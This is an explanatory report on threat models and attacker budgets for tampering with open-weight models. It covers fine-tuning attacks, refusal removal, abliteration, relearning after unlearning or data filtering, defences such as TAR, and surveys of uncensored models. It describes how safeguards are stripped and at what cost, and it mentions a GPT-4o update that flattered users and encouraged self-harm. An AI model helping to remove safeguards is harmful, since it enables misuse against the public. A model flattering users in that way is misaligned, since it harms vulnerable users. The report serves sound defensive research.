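# Threat models and attacker budgets for tampering with open-weight models

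## What the holder of the weights can do, and why a budget must be stated

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before release, developers commonly train safeguards into the weights that are meant to stop harmful use. For example, the model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or lack the knowledge to do so. But anyone who has the weights can change them. Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) so that a safeguard stops working.

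How well a safeguard holds depends on who attacks it and what resources they have. Researchers describe the attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, has and is allowed to do. The attacker budget is the part of the threat model that limits the attacker's training, data, search, skill, time and money. A safeguard's durability is how much of a stated budget it withstands.

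### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units ("neurons") arranged in layers and joined by connections. The weights are the strengths of these connections (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has about eight billion weights.

Training sets the values of a model's weights. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. The training algorithm then calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the prediction error. It processes a batch of text passages at a time, and each batch produces one update of the weights, called a step. The learning rate governs how far the weights move in a step. The model learns nothing if the rate is too low, and the updates damage its existing abilities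 if the rate is too high. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked a set of models with 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs in batches of eight. One pass through the data took 1,125 steps, and their three passes took 3,375.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses trillions of tokens and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues training with the same mechanics on a smaller, selected set of text. An attacker who fine-tunes a model to behave badly is using the same method that developers use to make it behave well.

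Refusal training, one of three kinds of safeguard that matter for tampering, fine-tunes a model on examples of harmful requests being refused. The knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights, so an attacker only has to remove the model's tendency to refuse, which is called refusal removal.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model without changing the rest, but in practice it often only hides the knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

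With pretraining data filtering, the developer removes hazardous text before the model is first trained, so an attacker has no hidden knowledge to reactivate and has to teach the subject from the start. This is called relearning, as is the recovery of unlearned knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning than safeguards added after pretraining did. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the evidence as favourable to filtering for whole fields of science but unfavourable for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. They also note that a filtered model can still answer dangerous questions when a user pastes the relevant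 textbook into the prompt.

### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model provides access to it through a chatbot or a programming interface. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that this lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. A developer who publishes the weights gives up nearly all of these abilities.

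The holder of the weights can start by removing the filters outside the model. Many developers run software alongside a closed model that screens questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer can ship the same software with an open-weight model, but the user decides whether to run it, and Casper and colleagues call switching it off trivial.

The developer also cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over three million downloads a month by the count of Casper and colleagues. A developer can stop distributing the weights, but existing copies keep working and people can keep sharing them.

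Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own or rented hardware, so the developer has no way of knowing that it happened. In the view of Tse and colleagues, safety training is therefore the only mitigation that still applies after release, and the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives further training by somebody else. Closed models can also be vulnerable to fine-tuning, since some companies sell it as a service and customers have used such services to override safeguards. The largest open-weight models, meanwhile, require substantial hardware and expertise to fine-tune, which keeps some attackers out, at least until somebody shares a modified copy.

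The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. The defender acts once, before release. The attacker then gets the finished weights, can read whatever the developer published about the defence, and chooses the data, training objective, settings and number of steps to suit. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a defender cannot win by training for longer, because the attacker sets the length of the attack after seeing the defence. The protection therefore has to hold at budgets larger than any the defender used to build or test it.

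### The compute-bounded adversary

If the attacker can do anything to the weights, the only thing left to limit is how much of it they can do. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, built a formal definition on this idea, drawing on earlier work by Henderson and colleagues about raising the cost of harmful uses. Let $f(M_t)$ be the harmfulness of model $M$ after the attacker has trained it for $t$ steps, and let $\varphi$ be the most harmfulness the defender will accept. The attack succeeds at the first step where the model crosses that line:

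$$t^* = \min\{t : f(M_t) > \varphi\}$$

Under strong resistance there is no such step, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance the step exists but comes after the attacker's budget of $T$ steps, so $t^* > T$. Rosati and colleagues suggest cryptographic locks on the weights as one possible route to strong resistance. Most fine-tuning defences aim for weak resistance, which has no meaning unless $T$ is specified.

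*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), usually called TAR after its method, Tampering Attack Resistance, gives a short, explicit threat model that includes a compute budget. The defender releases a model with a safeguard and wants it to score well on both safety and general ability. The adversary has unrestricted access to the weights and wants to push the safety score as low as possible within "reasonable compute limits, such as fine-tuning for 500 steps". The threat model assumes that the adversary does not spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, since anyone with that much could train a model with no safeguards. It covers only fine-tuning and excludes jailbreaks, which are attacks through cleverly worded prompts.

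TAR trains the model against a simulated version of this adversary. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard. A training loop then simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each, measures how well each one succeeded, and adjusts the weights from before the attack to make the same attack less effective. A second term in the objective penalises any loss of general ability. For the versions that restrict hazardous knowledge, the loop ran 750 times.

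The main test used multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B with no defence scored 70.5%. RMU, an established unlearning method, reduced that to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it again to an average of 64.9% across 26 set-ups. Under the same attacks, the TAR model rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%. The TAR defence also lowered general ability, with a score of 54.7% on unrelated subjects against 67.3% for the undefended model. The gain for refusal was much smaller. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary refusal-trained one.

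These are real gains against the stated adversary, and stating the adversary also makes it easy to see which attackers are excluded. An attacker with the weights on their own machine has no reason to limit themselves to fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that such an attacker may not need to modify the weights at all, because manipulating prompts or internal representations requires far fewer resources.

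Nothing in the threat model ties the 500-step figure to a particular attacker's budget. The other limit, a significant fraction of pretraining compute, is so much higher that an attacker could run many times 500 steps without approaching it. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The TAR experiments therefore cover the bottom of the range that the threat model allows and leave the range between 500 steps and the compute limit mostly untested.

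### Why a claim without a budget is empty

An attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, as Casper and colleagues state. The holder of the weights can set them to any values, including values that give a version of the model without the safeguards. In the worst case, finding those values requires redoing something like pretraining. A defender can only increase the amount of data and fine-tuning the attacker needs.

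Calling an open-weight model tamper-resistant tells the reader nothing unless the developer also states the attacker's budget. No open-weight model resists every attacker, and any model with a safeguard resists at least an attacker who trains for zero steps. Once the developer states a budget, another team can test the claim and refute it if it is false.

Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the attacker's budget. Zloczower and colleagues applied six published defences to four open-weight models and ran the same attack on each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 at 21 points during each run. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. A Llama-2 model with a defence called Vaccine went from 0.013 at release to 0.393 after 3,375 steps at the highest learning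 rate, and its general ability also rose. On Llama-3.1 at that rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The one clear exception was a defence called VAA on a model named Zephyr. Harmfulness never rose above 0.069, though the defended model was less capable from the start (0.425 against 0.664 on the capability tests). Whether VAA would survive a longer attack is unknown. Three passes over the data are still a finite budget, each run used a single random seed, and TAR was not among the six defences. I still take the result as strong evidence for the narrow conclusion that resistance at one training budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended a similar check for attacks on other machine-learning systems, doubling the number of attack iterations to see whether the attack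 gets any further.

A budget stated in a vague unit is not much better than none. Casper and colleagues say that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while independent testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred steps. Part of the apparent gap may well be real, but the two figures cannot be compared without knowing the batch size, because one counts examples and the other counts steps. An attack of 500 steps uses 4,000 examples in batches of eight and 32,000 in batches of 64.

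### The parts of a budget

Even a precise number covers only part of what a threat model needs. Take an attack that fine-tunes a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens. The figure fixes the amount of training and leaves open who does it, what they are after, and how many failed attempts they may throw away first. A full statement settles these matters, roughly in this order:

- The aim. An attacker who wants a model to stop refusing has an easier job than one who wants to restore missing knowledge. The aim also decides what counts as success. In the threat model of *TamperBench* (2026), a testing framework, an attack succeeds only if the safeguards weaken while the model keeps most of its general ability.
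- The people. A hobbyist with published tools and a team with the resources of a developer can do very different things with the same file.
- The kind of update. The attacker may change every weight or train only a small set of added or selected ones, which is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. TAR held up less consistently against the parameter-efficient kind.
- The search. An attacker who may try many settings and keep the best result is stronger than one who gets a single run.
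- The data. Someone has to find or write the text for the attack, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is.
- The compute and the money. Steps and tokens have to become hours of hardware and then a price, which one can set against the cost of getting an unsafeguarded model some other way.

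## Deciding what the attacker wants and what counts as success

A durability claim has to start with the attacker's aim, because the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs depends on it. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is far more than an attacker needs to stop a model refusing, but it may be too little to teach the model a subject it has never seen. The claim also needs a test for success, because two teams can run the same attack but report very different budgets if their tests differ.

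### Four routes to a harmful model

Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, as Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues showed in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The runs took 4 to 24 steps and raised compliance with questions about biological weapons in every model except the smallest Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from almost zero to 73% in eight steps.

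Abliteration, which edits a model to suppress its tendency to refuse without fine-tuning it on harmful examples, raised the same model to 98%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns more generally that safeguards which suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge in place remain vulnerable to attacks that require no training. These attacks take zero training steps, so a budget stated only in steps doesn't cover them.

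For relearning, the natural baseline is the same model without the safeguard, if one exists. The attack has fully succeeded when the attacked model performs as well as that baseline.

An attacker may also want to train a harmful skill into a model that never had it, with or without safeguards. Casper and colleagues treat adding harmful capabilities as a separate threat from removing safeguards, and cite open-weight variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss before release, a rare case of a developer testing how harmful its own model could become. Because no version of the model without safeguards already has the skill, success needs an absolute standard, such as the performance of a human expert or of a tool the attacker could get elsewhere. The budget depends mostly on how hard the skill is and how capable the model was initially.

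Finally, a developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples containing only safe answers, including explicit refusals. Compliance with the biological weapons questions still rose to 86%, higher than after the harmful fine-tuning. If a developer publishes such a model, a malicious user can get it without tampering with anything.

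A budget for accidental loss should describe what ordinary developers do. They may train for much longer than an attacker would, but they are not looking for the settings that do the most damage. A defence can help with accidents and do nothing against deliberate attacks. In the *TamperBench* experiments, the CRL defence lowered average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. After malicious attacks, the defended and undefended models both averaged 0.85. Even the benign figures describe bad accidents, because *TamperBench* searched over training settings and kept the most harmful result.

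### Why the budgets differ so much

Removing refusals gives the attacker access to knowledge the model already has. The 51 examples all teach the model one simple behavior, compliance, which carries over to requests outside the training set. A subject such as virology consists of many separate facts and methods, and learning one does not supply the rest. So an attacker who wants to restore a missing subject or add a new skill has to provide training material that covers it.

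The longest harmful fine-tuning run in the Safety Gap experiments had 24 steps of 16 examples each, or 384 examples counting repeats. Assuming an average of 200 tokens per example, the run used about 77,000 tokens. The relearning attack on a model of 6.9 billion parameters used 300 million tokens, nearly 4,000 times as many. The two attacks used different models and measures of success, so only the order of magnitude of this ratio is meaningful.

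Relearning can also take little training. An attacker who only has to uncover knowledge that unlearning hid is in much the same position as one removing refusals. Even knowledge the model never had can be learned quickly if the attacker's standard for success is low. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about one billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers. The largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Adding a second safeguard, which repeatedly trained the model during pretraining to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents, raised this to 2.09 million.

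Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that missing information alone does not make relearning slow. They constructed a very simple model that holds no information about a task and still learns it in one update, because its inputs are already in a form that makes the task easy. They also attacked a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model and its unfiltered counterpart, and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse depending on the attack conditions. The experiment covered 293 updates and three random seeds, so it does not show that filtering never helps. But a developer has to measure the relearning budget and cannot assume it is large because the knowledge is absent.

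### Harmfulness scores, proxy tests and real help

To measure refusal removal, researchers usually give the tampered model a set of harmful requests and score its responses. StrongREJECT, the main measure in *TamperBench*, uses a language model to rate whether each response complies, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds, then combines these ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

A wrong answer can convince someone without expertise. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can come from refusal or incompetence. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.64. *TamperBench* attributes the difference mainly to the base model's poor instruction-following, based on a reading of the responses. Scores also depend on the grader. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across malicious attacks with one StrongREJECT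 grader and 0.76 with another, so the average would meet a success threshold of 0.8 only with the first grader.

The usual measure of relearning is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The TAR results for biological knowledge came from its biology section. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that the questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous information rather than asking for that information directly, on the reasoning that a model without this expert knowledge would lack the hazardous knowledge too.

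WMDP accuracy doesn't measure whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73% on the biology questions both before and after the harmful fine-tuning, while its compliance rose from almost nothing to 73%. Recognising the right option among four is also easier than writing a correct procedure or working out why an experiment failed. A model with a poor score may still be able to look things up. However, Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find answers on the web more effectively than non-experts, so a model with little knowledge of a subject might also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

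The final measure of success is whether the model gives real help to a would-be wrongdoer. The most direct benchmark would ask the model realistic dangerous questions and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could itself be a serious security risk. It would also test only the model's answers. A person with correct instructions may lack the materials or practical skill to follow them, and may need help with problems that no list of questions anticipates. A trial comparing people who work with and without the model would measure real help more directly, but it would have to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

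### How the danger grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues combine willingness and knowledge in one estimate, which they call effective dangerous capability. They multiply WMDP accuracy by the share of dangerous questions the model complies with. The "safety gap" is the difference in this estimate before and after the safeguards are removed. The table gives their biology results for Llama models before and after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The effective dangerous capability values were calculated from their published accuracy and compliance figures.

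| Parameters | WMDP accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama-3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

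The smallest and largest models look almost equally safe with safeguards intact, but after tampering, the estimate for the largest is about twice that for the smallest. A developer who tests only the release version would miss this difference. The attack took few steps at every size, 10 for the smallest model and 20 for the largest, although each step takes more compute on a larger model.

However, the product is a crude measure. A model that complied with everything and guessed every WMDP answer at random would score 0.25. Nearly half of the growth in the table comes from higher compliance after the attack, so the growth reflects both how well the fine-tuning worked and how much the models knew. The Qwen products also level off, at about 0.74 for 7 billion parameters and 0.77 for 72 billion. Dombrowski and colleagues add that the estimate will be too high if models are worse at answering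 dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP. The evidence supports the direction of the trend in these two families, but a doubled product does not mean twice as much harm.

### Requiring the tampered model to stay useful

Fine-tuning can make a model answer any request but ruin its ability to answer well. *TamperBench* rules out such models with a utility constraint, which requires a tampered model to keep most of its general ability. The model must keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning on which guessing scores roughly 10%. Qwen3-8B starts at 59%, so it must score at least about 53% after tampering.

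Without the constraint, the search for the highest harmfulness score selected a version of Qwen3-8B that scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro. *TamperBench* argues that the grader rates such a model as harmful, but the model probably could not give much practical help. The constraint stops the search from exploiting the harmfulness score in this way, though the paper accepts that a real attacker may not need to meet it.

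This is a good argument for having a limit, but not for setting it at 10% in particular. When the team relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen models. They have evidence that MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases.

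Multiple-choice tests can still miss damage that a user would notice. In the Safety Gap experiments, harmful fine-tuning left the WMDP accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged but cut the rated quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70. That attack would pass a 10% limit on the drop in WMDP accuracy but fail the same limit on answer quality. The abliterated version scored 0.92 for quality and would pass both.

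The limit is relative to the model under attack, which a defence may already have damaged. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, and a more lenient grader gave it 24%. An attacker who starts from 18% only has to keep the score at about 16% to stay within the limit. Reporting the undefended model's score as well shows how much of the lost ability came from the defence.

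Some attackers would accept a larger loss than 10%. Someone producing abusive messages needs fluent text but has little use for graduate-level reasoning. An attacker with two models can use the damaged one only for questions the intact one refuses. A very large model that has lost a fifth of its ability may still be better than any small model the attacker could run. But someone who wants guidance through a long technical project may find even a 10% loss too large, because mistakes at one stage carry over to the next. The limit should therefore depend on the attacker's aim, and results at several limits are more informative than results at one.

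### One attack, three budgets

Even with the aim, the test and the utility constraint settled, somebody has to choose the score at which the safeguard counts as broken. An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a safeguard lowers a model's WMDP biology accuracy from 70% to 28%, and that accuracy after $t$ steps of fine-tuning is

$$A(t) = 28 + 42\left(1 - e^{-t/400}\right).$$

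The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens as it approaches the original 70%. Suppose also that the model loses 1% of its general ability for every 90 steps.

| Definition of success | Accuracy needed | Steps to break | General ability lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clearly better than guessing | 40% | 135 | 1.5% |
| Most of the lost knowledge restored | 60% | 575 | 6.4% |
| Close to the unprotected model | 68% | 1,218 | 13.5% |

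The safeguard and the attack are the same in every row, yet the largest budget is nine times the smallest. A developer who tests for 500 steps would measure 58% accuracy. With a threshold of 60%, the developer can truthfully report that the safeguard withstood the attack, even though the model has regained most of what it lost. If success required the full 70%, the attacker would never quite reach it, and the safeguard would appear to resist any amount of training.

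The utility constraint also changes the result. A 10% limit on lost utility ends the attack at step 900, when accuracy is just under 66%. The attacker who needs 68% fails under this limit but would succeed under a 20% limit. The 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues counts updates until the model crosses a stated threshold, as the 2024 definition did, but also includes a stated tolerance for lost utility.

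The right threshold depends on the question. A low threshold suits a developer who wants to know when any useful knowledge starts to return. A threshold close to the unprotected model's score shows how long the safeguard makes a difference. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own threshold.

The medical experiments by Glarou and Jaggi show the same problem in real data. Their threshold was the unfiltered model's error in predicting medical papers, and the largest model with both filtering and suppression reached it after 2.09 million tokens. When they continued the attack to roughly 16 million tokens, or 0.08% of the pretraining data, this model still did worse on medical questions than a model with filtering alone that had received the same fine-tuning. Suppression therefore still reduced performance on medical questions well after the safeguards had failed by the text-prediction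 measure, although the longer curves come from a single run.

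## Choosing which attackers to defend against

A durability claim has to specify which attackers it covers, but researchers have uneven evidence for deciding how much skill, money and patience to assume. They can count the modified models that people publish, but they can't see what anyone does with a private copy, and the most capable attackers have little reason to publish.

### Who weakens safeguards

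Developers who weaken refusals by accident, as in the Safety Gap experiments, may have professional skills and a company's budget. They are hard to count because most surveys find modified models by labels such as "uncensored", which these developers have no reason to use.

Most people who tamper deliberately and publish the result appear to be hobbyists. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, identified at least 1,055 producers of models altered to stop refusing requests, 61% of whom had published only one. But some hobbyists are very persistent, since 22 producers made 31% of the 3,471 original models, or about 49 each. They don't need much money. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites a team that removed most protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology.

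Some businesses sell access to models that don't refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 52 web applications built on such models. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If only a tenth of its users paid, the owners would take in about $28,000 a month, enough to pay for skills they lack. 10a Labs describes a company that did so by commissioning a custom model from an established producer.

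Criminals range from beginners to professional hackers. In three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys found hundreds of internet-accessible models with their guardrails explicitly removed, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax published as *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). These findings are evidence that criminals are interested in tampered models, but they don't show how much criminals would spend to tamper with one themselves.

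The evidence is thinnest for novices who want a model to teach them how to build a weapon. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat who allegedly asked an uncensored model about explosives. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with requests that a terrorist might make. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This is only weak reassurance because people can run these models privately. Novices may also not need to tamper with a model. In Tech Against Terrorism's research, an open-weight model helped more than seven times as often when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of a terrorist.

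Expert teams and states could do far more, but what they would spend on tampering is largely guesswork. The table's ranges for skill, money and patience are assumptions, and the last column gives the evidence behind them.

| Attackers | Skill | Money | Patience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental developers | Basic to professional | An ordinary project budget | Weeks, with no effort aimed at the safeguard | Measured in fine-tuning experiments |
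| Hobbyists | Following instructions to understanding model internals | $0 to $1,000 | Minutes to months | Measured output of 1,055 producers |
| Sellers | Competent, or able to hire | $1,000 to $100,000 | Months to years | Reported user numbers and prices |
| Criminals | None to professional hacking | $0 to $1 million | Days to months | Forum listings and exposed models |
| Novices seeking weapons knowledge | None | Under $1,000 | Unknown | A few reported cases |
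| Expert teams | Machine learning and the harmful subject | $1 million to $10 million | Months | One simulated attack by OpenAI |
| States | Any they choose to hire | $10 million or more | Years | Estimates for cyber operations |

### Counting modified models

Published counts of modified models range from about 3,500 to more than 29,000, largely because they cover different things. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 story from the US broadcaster NPR, reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure covers only one technique. However, according to research NPR cites from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, abliterated models now outnumber those modified in other ways.

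Sokhansanj's count, published in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025, covers 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files). He searched for words that suggest someone has removed a model's safeguards, but his list also included "roleplay", which may appear on some models whose safeguards are intact. The 20 modified models he then tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models, so the labels on those 20 were largely accurate.

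Lin and colleagues used a different method to count models without safeguards and found 11,598. They mapped how models and training datasets derive from one another and used the links to infer which models lacked safeguards. A random check of 84 found no errors. Their total includes models that never had safeguards, such as the original Mistral-7B, so it overstates the amount of tampering.

The 10a Labs survey found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, of which 8,164 were compressed copies of existing models and 3,471 were originals. An AI model sorted the repositories, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

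Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models in late September 2026, the largest and most recent figure. In the 10a Labs survey, about 20% of the repositories returned were original uncensored models. If that share held here, the 29,000 would include around 5,700 originals. This is only a rough estimate because the two searches differed.

These totals are weak evidence of how many attackers intend harm. Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, Yacine Jernite, told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", and some security researchers need models that will discuss attacks. When 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications that used uncensored models, it classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

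The more important limitation for a developer is that the counts mostly concern refusal removal. They are good evidence that many people will attack a popular model's refusals soon after its release, but not that any of them would assemble hundreds of millions of tokens to restore missing knowledge.

### How much skill refusal removal still takes

According to 10a Labs, removing refusals required working knowledge of a model's internals before November 2025. A free tool released late that year reduced the work to a single command. Producers had published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months, and this rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of known producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055 in that later period.

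The tool probably explains only part of this growth. It accounted for 54% of the 338 new originals a month in early 2026. The other 155 or so a month were made by other or unidentified methods, and they alone exceed the monthly total before the tool appeared. Some of them may have been made with the tool but not labelled, but interest in uncensored models may also have been growing for other reasons.

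Financial Times reporters tried the tool on Meta's Llama 3.3 while investigating modified models with the AI safety company Alice. According to their story, reprinted in The Irish Times in 2026 as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, this took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The altered model discussed topics that the original had refused, including toxins. The reporters did not say how much general ability it kept, so the test does not show that the attack would satisfy a utility constraint. In the Safety Gap experiments, however, abliteration barely affected the quality of a smaller Llama model's harmless answers.

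Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior employee at a leading AI laboratory and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. His claim about the past is hard to reconcile with the roughly 640 producers who were already publishing uncensored models before the tool existed. His claim about laptops is consistent with the test, at least for small models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that the work once took "a more informed and persistent actor", a more moderate claim that fits the counts better.

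Attackers can also remove safeguards soon after a model is released. Tech Against Terrorism reports that abliterated versions of popular open-weight models appear less than three days after release. The tool's developer says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

A threat model for refusal removal should assume an attacker with no special skill, because a one-command tool can suppress refusals. The same assumption would be too pessimistic for relearning, where such a tool doesn't help and the attacker has to choose suitable text, run the training and recognise whether the model has learned anything correct.

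### RAND's tiers as a scale

Labels such as "hobbyist" and "criminal" are too vague for comparing durability claims. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, has a more precise scale, developed with security experts to help AI companies protect secret weights from theft. Each tier describes an operation by its people, time and total budget.

| Tier | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget up to |
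|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
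| 5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion |

The labels are only examples, and the resources define each tier. RAND has since applied the scale to protecting the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. The scale is also useful for tampering threat models, but several parts need to change.

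Tampering with a model takes different expertise from breaking into a network. A professional who can break into a company's network may never have trained a language model, while a graduate student in machine learning may know how to fine-tune one but have almost no money. RAND combines skill, staff and money into a single scale in which every tier includes the abilities of those below it, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. For tampering, a developer should state the attacker's skill and money separately.

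Thieves need a way into the organisation that holds the weights, which is why RAND's definitions mention existing access and cyberattack infrastructure and why its third tier includes disgruntled employees. An attacker who can download an open-weight model doesn't need that access, though an insider's knowledge of how the developer trained the model could still help.

Attackers can also retry at little risk. RAND rates how likely a single operation is to succeed with a given method. A thief who fails may alert the target, but a tamperer can fail a hundred times on a private computer without the developer knowing. The number of attempts therefore matters more in tampering, and the threat model should state how many the attacker gets.

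RAND's budgets don't specify how much of the money is for compute. The fourth tier has $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 each, which salaries alone could use up. Two attackers with the same total budget could run very different amounts of training, so a developer who borrows the scale needs to add a separate figure for compute.

The top tier matters less for tampering because an organisation with $1 billion might train its own model instead, like the adversaries that the TAR threat model excludes. Durability matters most against attackers who can afford to modify a model but not to make an equally good one.

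### OpenAI's simulated expert team

OpenAI modelled an attacker of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The computing budget alone would equal or exceed the entire budget of the third tier on RAND's scale.

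The simulated adversary also had strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own system, which few outside attackers could match. They attacked gpt-oss-120b to remove its refusals and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and after mild tuning of the training settings, its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The refusal safeguard would probably also have failed against an attacker with a much smaller budget.

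For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering questions. The training data combined public and internal biology datasets with laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted. The public datasets included the WMDP questions, so the model could score well on WMDP by remembering the answers. The team therefore measured its ability with other tests.

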